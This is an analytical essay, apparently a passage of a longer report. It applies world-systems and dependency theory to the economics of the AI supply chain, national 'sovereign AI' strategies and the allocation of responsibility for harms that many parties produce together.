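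Model development gets most of the public attention and has by far the lowest margin. Anthropic's 10% margin also leaves out some real costs, such as shares given to staff. Counting everything, the company lost $80 billion in the half-year, though most of that was a paper loss from a change in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on computing, about 48% of its $11.6 billion in revenue.

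Wallerstein would attribute Anthropic's margin of near 10% to competition. Anthropic's customers can switch to OpenAI or Google, or to a downloadable model a few months behind, while Anthropic has far fewer chip suppliers to choose from. But Anthropic is also young, its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, and fast-growing companies often earn little at first. If its margin is still near 10% once growth slows, competition will be the better explanation.

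Cloud computing lies somewhere between chips and models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 61% of the general cloud market, and their position looks strong. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and equipment, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and it can't cancel 70% of them by value. But chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, by Tully's figures, so operators pass much of their revenue on to chip companies. Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips itself. We can't tell how core-like cloud computing is from the cloud companies' published profits, because these include a lot of ordinary storage and computing.

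Wallerstein is interested in the accumulation of capital, and profit margins are a weak measure of it because they leave out how much capital a company had to invest. If two companies each make a yearly profit of 60 on sales of 100, but one needed 100 of investment and the other 600, the first earns 60% a year on its capital and the second 10%. TSMC has to build factories and Nvidia doesn't, so their returns on capital probably differ more than the margins in the table do.

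### Mines and monopolies

Mining seems the obvious place to look for AI's periphery. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, writes that mining communities in Congo and Chile suffer environmental damage and ill health without matching compensation. He gives no figures for miners' pay or mining companies' profits, so his account shows harm more clearly than a transfer of value.

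Minerals are not uniformly peripheral either. Lyu (2026), in *Revisiting World-Systems Theory in the Age of Dual-Core Competition*, notes that China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earth elements. The threat works because China dominates the refining of these metals. Refining might earn modest profits and still give the Chinese government strong leverage. A chokepoint, which lets whoever controls it withhold supply, is therefore different from a core-like process, which earns high profits, although Nvidia's position is both.

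*Artificial Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Global Inequality*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that Northern technology companies push the environmental costs of AI onto the Global South. This is plausible for mining but less convincing for data centres, since about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. A very large data centre can use as much electricity as 80,000 American households, and most people living near these data centres are Americans.

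### Pay for data work

Before a model can learn from examples, annotators often have to label them, for instance by outlining pedestrians in photographs or marking the better of two answers. Timcke says Kenyan annotators earn $1 to $2 an hour, but he cites research published in 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to current pay. He adds that platforms usually pay by the task, which makes income unpredictable, and that annotators have little legal protection and few chances to organise.

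The best-known recent fieldwork is by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, who call the hidden labour behind AI part of an "extraction machine" in their 2024 book. Wilkinson (2026), in *Theorising the Interregnum*, draws on it to describe Kenyan annotators on poverty wages and content moderators in the Philippines traumatised by violent images. Such evidence establishes that these conditions exist and what they are like, but it can't establish how common they are among data workers worldwide. An employer would also reply that the fair comparison is with other jobs open to the same people.

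Timcke reports that signing bonuses for top AI researchers have reached nine figures. An annotator who earned $2 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 25,000 years to earn $100 million. Scarcity explains much of this gap, because far fewer people can lead the development of a frontier model than can label photographs.

An ordinary economist would also explain the difference in pay by scarcity. Dependency theorists add that employers can send work across borders more easily than workers can move to where wages are higher. To test their claim, a researcher could compare the pay of annotators in Kenya and the United States who do the same task equally well. A large gap would be better evidence of unequal exchange than the gap between annotators and star researchers, who do different jobs.

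Data-labelling companies can be rich even when their workers are poor. When Meta bought 49% of the American company Scale AI in June 2025, the price valued the whole company at $29 billion. Timcke attributes much of that value to the difference between rich-country expertise and cheap labelling. Meta may also have been paying for Scale's managers, customers and software. Either way, calling data labelling a "peripheral step" hides the division between the labelling company and its workers.

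Low pay saves AI developers a significant amount, but one of Anthropic's size could afford to pay annotators much more. If such a developer relied on 20,000 full-time annotators who earned $2 an hour, their wages would come to $80 million a year. Paying them ten times as much would cost $800 million, which is a seventh of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. The whole industry employs many more annotators, but it also has much more revenue.

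If that guess is roughly right, low pay helps developers but isn't the main reason for their growth. Brenner drew the same distinction about older industries. The estimate also makes low pay harder to defend, because a developer can't easily claim that paying annotators more would put it out of business.

Timcke makes a broader claim about the millions of people who are paid nothing for the text that models learn from, which they wrote for other purposes and in languages including Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba. He regards this as unequal exchange on a larger scale than ordinary commodity production, but he doesn't estimate the value transferred. He also says that English makes up about 60% to 70% of training data. Many people in poor countries write in English, but so do most Americans and Britons, so a large share of the unpaid writers probably live in the core. They may have a grievance against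 AI companies, but it isn't mainly one between rich and poor countries.

### High profits without command

Some of the scarcest steps in AI production take place in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, none of which dominates the world. They can still be core states in Wallerstein's sense. He uses "hegemon" for a core state that outdoes all the others for a time, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, and most core states never become one.

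The harder problem is that high profits and political power no longer go together. In Wallerstein's account, a strong state protects its leading companies and shapes the market in their favour. TSMC has its government's support, but American rules determine which Chinese customers may buy the most advanced AI chips it makes. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its best machine to China after American pressure. South Korea, which Wallerstein counted as semi-peripheral in 2004, is now home to SK hynix, which has an operating margin of 80%. Even the profits may not stay in the country, since SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, wherever they live.

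Lyu also argues that control over the rules of trade, finance and technical standards, which she calls "institutional chokepoints", helps keep the hierarchy in place even when production moves. Her cases are mostly about payments. For example, El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender partly to depend less on the dollar, but prices were volatile, public use was patchy, and the country gained no clear independence.

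Amy Quark's research on cotton, which Bair describes, is better evidence for the role of rules. The United States had kept its lead in the cotton trade partly by defining quality standards and the procedures for checking quality. China, the largest importer, then used its buying power to win revised standards and a larger say in how the system ran, although it did not displace the United States. A buyer can therefore influence a chain's rules without controlling any scarce step, as the EU tries to do with AI.

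Lyu also expects the rivalry between the United States and China to give other countries room to bargain, especially where it weakens the enforcement of rules. The United Arab Emirates' deal for Nvidia chips fits the expectation about bargaining, but with chips the rivalry has often made enforcement stricter. The American rule of November 2026, a response to competition with China, gives data centres in Malaysia less freedom to choose their customers. A country seems to gain more from the rivalry when it has something both sides want, such as cheap energy, than when one side mainly wants it to refuse the other.

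### Is China a second core?

Lyu describes the present system as "dual-core" but makes clear that the two cores are not equally powerful. Wilkinson prefers "semi-core", Ege Demirel's term for states with military strength, advanced technology and a rival vision of world order, and applies it to China and Russia.

China has leading AI developers, its own chip designers and the best downloadable model, while Russia has no comparable position at any of the steps examined here. But China still depends on others. According to Timcke, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC remains several generations behind TSMC, and heavy state spending has brought limited results at the most advanced level. Chinese cities also issue vouchers that cover 30% to 60% of the cost of training AI models. Timcke thinks China could gain more by spreading AI through its factories and offices than by having the best model, but he considers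 China unlikely to replace the United States as hegemon in the medium term.

China also fits Wallerstein's definition of the semi-periphery, as Brazil and India did in 2004, but nobody expects Brazil to build a complete chip industry of its own. The term "semi-core" at least marks this difference. It would be more useful if its supporters said what measurable share of production, or what level of independence from foreign suppliers, qualifies a country as semi-core.

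Wilkinson's evidence for China's rival vision is mainly a 2023 government white paper and writing on Chinese Marxism. He contrasts a Western habit of thinking in "either/or" with a Chinese one of holding opposites together. A white paper is much better evidence of how a government wants others to see it than of what it will do when its interests conflict with a neighbour's, and Wilkinson warns against treating Chinese history as a guarantee.

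Wilkinson's more original claim is that engineers could decide how the rivalry turns out, because both sides need them and some have worked in both systems. He cites the 5,000 Google workers who signed a letter against a military AI project called Maven, which Google then gave up. That shows scarce workers can stop a contract. In his other main case, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but management made that decision and staff supported it. Neither case involved cooperation between American and Chinese engineers. To support that part of the argument, Wilkinson would need interviews with people who had worked in both countries, and he presents none.

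### Is the boom a sign of American decline?

Timcke thinks AI investment is a response to a crisis in American capitalism. He starts from Marx's view that only labour creates surplus value. As companies spend more on machines and a smaller share on workers, profits should tend to fall relative to the capital invested. AI is an extreme case. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $5 million, and training GPT-4 three years later cost about $100 million, nearly all of it for computing.

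He combines this with Giovanni Arrighi's theory that a leading power enters its "autumn" when its investors turn from production to finance, as British investors did in the late nineteenth century. He sees signs of this in AI's continuing losses and very high company valuations. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025, when its annualized revenue was about $12 billion.

Many of Timcke's figures on losses are from 2025, and some are now out of date. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix together made operating profits of about $168 billion in their latest quarters, though some of that came from phones and other products. The industry seems able to make money, and it involves a great deal of physical production. Timcke acknowledges that AI investment mixes material and financial expansion, but that makes his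 theory hard to test, since either kind of growth can be made to fit it.

His best reply would be that the chip companies' profits are mostly other companies' spending. If AI developers can't earn enough from their customers, the orders will eventually stop. Anthropic has committed to $441 billion in contracts it can't cancel, or about nine and a half years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. Its revenue may keep growing fast enough to cover them, but if it doesn't, the losses will spread well beyond Anthropic. A crash would still not prove American decline. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but American companies went on to dominate the internet.

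### Cheaper models and cheaper labour

Downloadable models could spread the gains from AI more widely than one would guess from chip profits. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi pays 100 a month for software that writes up doctors' notes, 60 for the model and 40 for computing. It switches to a free model, uses the cheaper service three times as much, and now pays 120 for computing. The clinic gets three times the service for 20% more money. The original developer loses 60, and the clinic's computing suppliers receive three times as much as before.

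Critics of world-systems analysis would rightly emphasise that the clinic's patients are better off. Wallerstein would point out that one quasi-monopoly has eroded while another has grown, and he would expect the eroded business to move to countries with lower wages. The evidence so far partly fits that expectation, since the best free models come mainly from China, but few come from anywhere poorer.

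AI may pose a deeper challenge to the theory by reducing the demand for cheap labour. Lyu says that poorer countries' advantage in labour costs is rapidly disappearing as investors turn to automation, but she gives no data on wages, jobs or investment. Timcke argues more cautiously that the route South Korea and Taiwan took may close if factories can run with few workers before a poor country has industrialised.

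This could make the world more unequal while weakening Wallerstein's explanation of that inequality, which relies partly on exchange with low-wage producers. If machines in the core did those producers' work, poor countries would suffer because rich ones no longer needed their labour. Rich countries might still want poor countries' minerals, land and customers, so the exchange wouldn't end completely. Estimates by Hickel and colleagues of the labour behind international trade could help test this. If the North's net gain of Southern labour starts to shrink as automation spreads, and the income gap still widens, exclusion will be a better description than unequal exchange.

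## What can a country outside the core do?

Many governments planning an AI strategy start from what the leading countries have, such as data centres, chips and a large model of their own. Country-level analysis supports this approach, because whatever made those countries strong should help any country that acquires it. The world-systems critique implies that copying them will often disappoint, because part of their advantage comes from supplying what other countries lack.

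Unless "disappoint" is defined, the prediction can't be proved wrong. Governments usually promise less dependence on foreign suppliers and a bigger share of the profits from AI. Here, a programme disappoints if it delivers neither, even if it gives local hospitals a useful service. The two views make different predictions about five courses of action.

| Course | Country-level prediction | World-systems prediction |
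|---|---|---|
| Build data centres at home | More computing makes the country more capable and more independent | The country still depends on the same chip designers, who take much of the money |
| Buy from both American and Chinese suppliers | Two suppliers are safer than one | The protection lasts only while both powers tolerate it |
| Specialise in a step others need | Any country with the right skills and policies can do it | Only a few can, and their customers will look for alternatives |
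| Pool purchases or research | Bigger buyers get better terms | Members bargain better but are still buyers |
| Withdraw from dependence | The country loses the gains from trade and falls behind | Theorists disagree: some expect development, others failure |

### Building data centres at home

Sovereign AI, a state's effort to control its own AI infrastructure or models, has spread quickly. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries since 2023. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects were for infrastructure, mostly computing. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia as a primary driver of the idea and a main beneficiary. Nvidia's interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but if dozens of governments follow its advice at once, they bid against one another for scarce chips,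 and Nvidia gains whether or not their projects succeed.

India has 11 projects, more than any other country. Its government subsidises access for start-ups and researchers to a public pool of about 18,000 chips, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of what Google alone owns. If all the chips were H100s, a single developer would have to occupy the whole pool for about seven months to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the American threshold for a frontier model. The programme has still helped Indian developers, and Indian-trained models were on show at the Delhi summit in February 2026.

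A government that spends $1 billion on a data centre sends most of the money abroad, because most of the cost is for chips and other equipment. It may also need a foreign company to run the site, as many countries do. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares such deals with the railways and ports that European companies built and ran in nineteenth-century colonies. The comparison fits a data centre that only its foreign operator can run, but not India's compute pool, where an elected government decides who gets access and at what price.

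### Malaysia's hedge

Malaysia has welcomed both American and Chinese companies, and hosts data centres of Amazon and Alibaba. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, argues that this gives Malaysia an alternative if either the United States or China threatens to cut off access. However, data in Malaysia may then fall under both American and Chinese law.

For several years the policy attracted investment. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that approved investment in data centres rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when it made up 43.9% of all approved investment. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

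In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule on data centres with Chinese customers. On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and six related entities over the suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed had earlier denied evading export controls. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia's government responded by arranging to tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

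Even before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, perhaps for six months. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen", but he is a single anonymous source. A property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre state, said that investors had become choosier but had not left.

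Malaysia had hedged between American and Chinese cloud companies, but both relied on American chips. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. A single American rule could therefore threaten both sides of the hedge. To find this shared dependence, an analyst would have to trace each supplier's chips, not just count the suppliers. Huawei's chips would have been a better hedge, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

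So far the result fits the world-systems prediction, though the country-level view can explain the boom, since Malaysia's policies did attract the investment. Most of the buildings will still be there next year. If American customers replace the Chinese ones, Malaysia will keep its industry but will no longer be able to use it to hedge between the two countries.

### Specialising in a step others need

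Chatham House suggests that countries with existing industrial strengths focus on becoming indispensable at one step of the AI supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea are the obvious models. Japan has a less well-known speciality in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits on silicon.

*What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) describes what happened when Japan used this position. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea, which then found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. The restrictions required no public spending, but they gave South Korea a reason to diversify. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR for $6 billion, and by May 2026 the fund was considering selling it. Christoph thinks the purchase added little leverage because Japan's export laws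 already covered the company.

South Korea's search for other suppliers fits Wallerstein's view that quasi-monopolies erode. But Japan is a rich country, so this case shows what happens once a country has a specialised position more than how a poorer country could get one.

This advice also works for only a limited number of countries. If five governments each built a photoresist industry, chipmakers would get cheaper supplies, but none of the five would have much power over the chipmakers. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes coordinated specialisation, which could avoid such duplication if each country trusted its partners to keep supplying it.

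Many poorer countries can offer electricity, water and land, which are valuable because data centres increasingly struggle to find them. But Christoph points out that host countries compete for the same projects and often give that value away through cheap power and tax holidays. Hosting is then a peripheral process by Wallerstein's definition, however advanced the machines are.

### Pooling

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing shares publicly owned machines with researchers across southern Africa, and the EU pools money for supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. Sharing saves money because few research groups need a supercomputer all year. One political drawback is that members have to agree on where the machine goes and who uses it first.

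Pooled purchasing is less common. Governments in South-east Asia, Africa and the Gulf still mostly negotiate with suppliers one at a time, according to Christoph. If ten of them jointly ordered 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, the order would total $800 million, or about 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia would have little reason to offer a discount while chips were scarce. The same ten countries might do better with model developers, which have more rivals and much thinner margins.

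Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers commit to buying from one another's companies, which would guarantee customers for new suppliers. Governments might have to accept worse products for some years. This approach is closer than a bulk order to what Taiwan and South Korea did, because it could turn some of the buying countries into sellers.

Research is the easiest thing to pool, because any number of countries can use an open model at once. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus in September 2025. Training took over 10 million chip-hours, which would cost about $72 million to rent at $7.19 an hour, the November 2026 price of a newer Nvidia chip. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS says the result beat one of Meta's models. Apertus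 gives Switzerland no bargaining power because anyone can have it, but its users have a model that nobody can switch off.

### Delinking

The Egyptian economist Samir Amin argued that poor countries should "delink". A delinked country would still trade, but it would base that trade on what it decided it needed for its own development, rather than letting world prices determine what it produced. Frank gave similar advice, while Wallerstein thought delinking impossible.

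China is the closest example in AI, though American export controls forced part of the policy on it. Lyu describes a strategy that centres on domestic demand and home-grown technology but keeps exports as a source of growth, which is closer to Amin's idea than to isolation. She also says it requires long and risky investment in research, in a country whose local governments already have heavy debts.

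The results vary by step. China's best models are close to the frontier, but despite its huge home market, its developers still lease American chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment calls self-sufficiency across the whole AI supply chain "a logistical impossibility for most countries", and China's experience supports that. An admirer of Amin could reply that the four years since the first American chip controls are a short time to build an industry.

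A country can also delink at one step without trying to delink at the others. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers would have kept access to its model in June 2026, when users of Fable 5 lost access to theirs, but it would still have to buy its next chips from abroad.

### The oil comparison

Oil-producing countries once won control of an industry that foreigners had built. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares their struggle with the present one over AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American companies held exclusive rights to oil-bearing land in the Middle East under agreements called concessions. In Iran, a British company paid the government royalties under complicated formulas, which helped the company turn political disputes into technical ones.

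In 1962 a United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. That gave governments a legal argument for nationalising foreign oil companies, and many did so over the next two decades. Producers also coordinated their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months from late 1973. The producing countries gained ownership, revenue and influence over the world's supply.

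They gained much less expertise. The foreign companies had mostly taught local staff to operate particular machines and kept engineering and research abroad, so the new owners still needed outsiders to run and improve the industry. A world-systems analyst would add that high oil revenues didn't turn most producers into core economies.

The oil producers' methods would be hard to repeat with AI. The oil companies needed the host country's oil, whereas a country that wants sovereign AI is usually the one buying the scarce good, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. A nationalised oil well can also produce for decades, and any refinery can use the oil. Chips in a nationalised data centre are out of date within a few years, and the replacements would have to come from the companies that the government had just antagonised. A cartel of host countries would have little to withhold, because most AI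 computing is already in the United States.

Language data is the best candidate for an AI equivalent of oil. Only Telugu speakers can supply Telugu, for example, yet Yew and colleagues cite figures showing that the labelling company Scale AI paid $1.43 an hour for work in Telugu and $21.55 for work in German. Being the only source gives Telugu speakers no bargaining power because tens of millions of them compete for such work individually. Oil producers had a similar problem until they coordinated. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, has done something comparable on a small scale by building a speech dataset for its language and licensing it on terms that keep the benefits in the community.

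The more useful lesson from oil is about training. After nationalisation, the Saudi oil company Aramco began scoring its suppliers on how much they trained Saudis, did research in the country and paid in salaries to Saudis. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. An Indian official could ask how many of those developers could do the same work on another company's chips.

### Gaining from ambiguity

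Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about countries between the two great powers. She studies "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and avoid committing fully to either side. Nobody can establish that a model is safe by inspecting its workings alone, so governments increasingly rely on audits and certificates. Tran argues that this gives influence to countries whose institutions both sides trust. Uncertainty about which technology or power will prevail is also a reason to delay commitments that would be hard to reverse.

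South Korea is her example of delay. In 2024 more than half of its chip exports went to China, while its security depended on the United States. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks and has published a framework for AI governance that industry groups use as a template. India used its leadership of the G20 in 2023 to put development and inclusion on the international agenda for AI.

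Lyu expects gains like these to fade where the technology still depends on standards, capital and compliance systems from the core. The Korean case supports this view more than Tran's account suggests. By mid-2025, American officials were signalling that they might withdraw the waivers. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework as partial protection, but the Trump administration had dropped the framework by then.

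It is also unclear how much ambiguity contributed. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs, which would give it leverage even if its loyalties were clear. Malaysia's loyalties were at least as ambiguous, but it supplied nothing as hard to replace and had to accept the American rule within days. This suggests that ambiguity helps mainly when a country has something scarce to offer.

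Singapore may be the harder case for Lyu, because a reputation for fair audits doesn't depend on anyone's export licence. Better evidence would be Washington or Beijing changing a decision because of a Singaporean certificate. Tran describes her three cases as an initial exploration and doesn't claim that the governments planned their strategies in advance. All three countries are fairly successful, so we can't tell from them how often the approach fails.

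### What national policy can still change

National policy can still be useful even if the critique is right. Malaysia, for instance, doesn't require data centres to disclose their final users. In November its officials were checking with customs whether chips had left the country and asking foreign governments for evidence. A disclosure requirement would not have stopped the American rule, but the government would have known how much of the industry depended on Chinese customers while there was still time to limit the risk.

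Some countries outside the core are less constrained than others. South Korea has memory chip makers, India has a large home market and many engineers, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI. According to Brookings, Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most governments there have much less to bargain with.

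A government can use the critique to test any plan by asking whether it would still work if every other country adopted it. Being able to change suppliers would still work, and might become easier as more customers demanded it, whereas leverage from a scarce step in the supply chain would not. Christoph recommends contracts with several vendors, but warns that they let a buyer leave a vendor only if it has tested the move. A finance ministry that can't afford a data centre can still check once a year whether its tax system runs on a second company's cloud.

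## Who should answer for harm that many parties produce together?

World-systems analysts may be right that annotators in Nairobi earn little because of Kenya's place in the world economy. But the world economy isn't a legal entity that an annotator can sue, and even a good explanation of her low pay doesn't settle who should do something about it.

A party can also be answerable for a harm it only partly caused. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions that the American communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo had not made the recording, but fining it was reasonable because a phone company can check where its calls come from.

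### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in a 1996 article, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits that article for machine learning.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen recorded job interviews. A transcription service gets 3% of words wrong for most speakers but 10% for people with a strong regional accent. A scoring program then marks down transcribed answers that don't make sense. The employer meets only the top tenth of applicants, and almost nobody with the accent gets through. Each party can defend what it did. All transcription services make mistakes, the scoring program correctly marked down nonsense, and the employer can't meet everyone.

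Suppose also that a change by any one of the three parties would have let these applicants through. Each party's choice was then necessary for the harm. In that sense each accounts for 100% of it, and the three shares add up to 300%. So a court can't divide the damages by working out what percentage of the harm each party caused.

It needs some other basis. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the business that uses the AI. In the example, the transcription company probably knows its error rates and can improve them, while only the employer knows whom it turned away.

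The law also has two blunter rules, which compensate the victim without proof that the payer caused all the harm. Under joint and several liability, an applicant could claim the whole sum from any one of the three, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. Strict liability makes a party pay even if it was not at fault, and according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the problem of many hands has already led some people to argue for it.

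### Services built on other services

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the people who contribute to a system now often work for separate organisations. A software company used to build other people's components into its product and ship it. Today many suppliers run their components as online services, which they can change or withdraw at any time. The interview software, for example, might send each recording to one company's servers and the transcript to another's. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that nobody can understand one of these companies apart from its supply chain. Dependency theorists make a similar claim about countries.

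Their most useful idea is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. It normally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. The transcription service may not know that its text decides who gets a job, and the employer doesn't know what recordings the service learned from. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessments, because a good assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it, and often no single party knows both.

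Cobbe and colleagues don't conclude that everyone is equally responsible. Some companies only provide supporting services, while a few, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are important in many supply chains. A small developer may be unable to operate without its AI provider, but the provider would lose little if that developer left.

Legal roles can place responsibility on the party with less control. European data protection law puts most duties on the "controller" of personal data and far fewer on a "processor", which only follows the controller's instructions. AI providers typically claim in their contracts to be processors. The customer is then the controller, even if it is a small firm that could not negotiate the terms and does not know how the model works. The EU's highest court looks at who actually has control, regardless of the contract's wording, but it can do so only if someone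 brings a case.

This is a strong argument for tracing the chain before deciding whom to hold to account. It helps less with the decision itself, because Cobbe and colleagues offer no concrete proposals and accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Tracing chains is also still hard. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on how the organisations in them are connected as relatively underdeveloped.

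### Somebody else's job

Engineers' beliefs about their work add to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. They consistently recognised that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

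One interviewee near the start of the chain compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel. He didn't know how he could stop that. An engineer further along had built translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead close to the users made virtual-reality software for defence companies and was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

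Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing about the rest. Modularity makes big programs manageable, but it also makes it seem professional not to ask where one's part will go. Money is also a factor, as one interviewee worried that raising ethics with every customer would drive some away.

Some engineers did act. A client asked one team for software to track garment workers' movements. An engineer who watched the training videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept delaying the project until the client lost interest. Another team removed parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it easy to identify people.

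The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because the sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts. It also records engineers' beliefs about who has control, which are sometimes wrong. The translation engineer, for instance, could have vetted the parts he used or chosen others. A larger study by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 71 people working in language-model supply chains, supports the general picture. It suggests that companies may trust one another too much when they know little about the chain or have little power in it.

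If engineers believe that dealing with harm is somebody else's job, a checklist asking them to consider harm won't achieve much. Widder and Nafus suggest, among other things, that customers question their suppliers, as they already do with physical goods. A customer could ask whether the people who labelled the data earned a proper wage.

### Responsibility without blame

This question arose earlier in the clothing industry. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of the interview study, recalls that Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them. Campaigners against sweatshops rejected this argument and made demands of shoppers and universities too. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young sought to explain how such demands could be fair. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the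 American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer. The importer dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among several factories and people sewing at home.

If a factory manager has a worker beaten, he is guilty and the law should punish him. Young calls this the liability model. It assigns responsibility for a past harm to whoever caused it knowingly and voluntarily, and it treats the harm as a departure from normal conditions. But low wages are normal in these factories. The owner can say, often truthfully, that competitors would undercut him if he paid more, and the government can say that investors would go to another country. Young thinks that if campaigners got one factory closed, two more would probably open elsewhere.

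Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility mainly concerns future action, and people can meet it only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying a brand changes nothing. The workers share it too, since they know the most about their conditions. She keeps the liability model for people like the violent manager.

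Under Iris Marion Young's social connection model, responsibility varies with power, privilege, interest and collective ability, as Gunnemyr (2020) explains in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*. All four apply to the low pay of data workers. A big AI developer has power because it can decide what it will pay for labelling, whereas a contractor that competes on price has much less choice. Shareholders and well-paid engineers are privileged by the arrangement and could accept a change without losing much. Annotators have the strongest interest in better pay, though they risk losing work if they demand it. Groups that can already act together have collective ability. For example, universities that buy AI services jointly could require a minimum rate for annotators in their contract.

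By these criteria, the developer should do far more than someone who uses a chatbot twice a week. The developer also has less excuse than a clothing factory owner, because labelling wages are probably small compared with its spending on computing.

Critics object that when everyone shares a responsibility, no one can be held to it. The developer, the contractor and the chatbot user could each sign a petition and claim to have done their part, and no court could rule that they hadn't. Young replies that shared responsibility need not be equal, and that people can still ask whoever has the most power what they have done. She adds that accusing people tends to make them defensive, and that in a long chain they can always point to someone else who is also involved.

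This reply works well for someone organising a campaign but poorly for someone trying to enforce a rule. Young's 2005 essay doesn't say how much is enough and leaves most of that question for later work. To bind a developer, somebody has to turn the shared responsibility into a definite duty, such as a legal minimum rate for labelling work. The liability model can then apply to companies that pay less.

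Gunnemyr objects instead that taking part in a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. A trade union federation that has never used AI might be the organisation best able to help annotators bargain. If it ought to help, that is mainly because it can, rather than because of any connection to the AI industry. The objection matters for AI because so many people now take part in some small way that participation hardly narrows down who is responsible.

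### The example of carbon accounting

Climate researchers have long used different rules to assign the same harm to different parties. Suppose a Chinese mill burns Australian coal to make steel for a British bridge, and emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Territorial accounting assigns the emissions to China, where they were released. Consumption accounting assigns them to Britain, because the steel is used there. A third method assigns them to the Australian company that mined the coal. All three are correct, but adding them together would count the same 1,000 tonnes three times.

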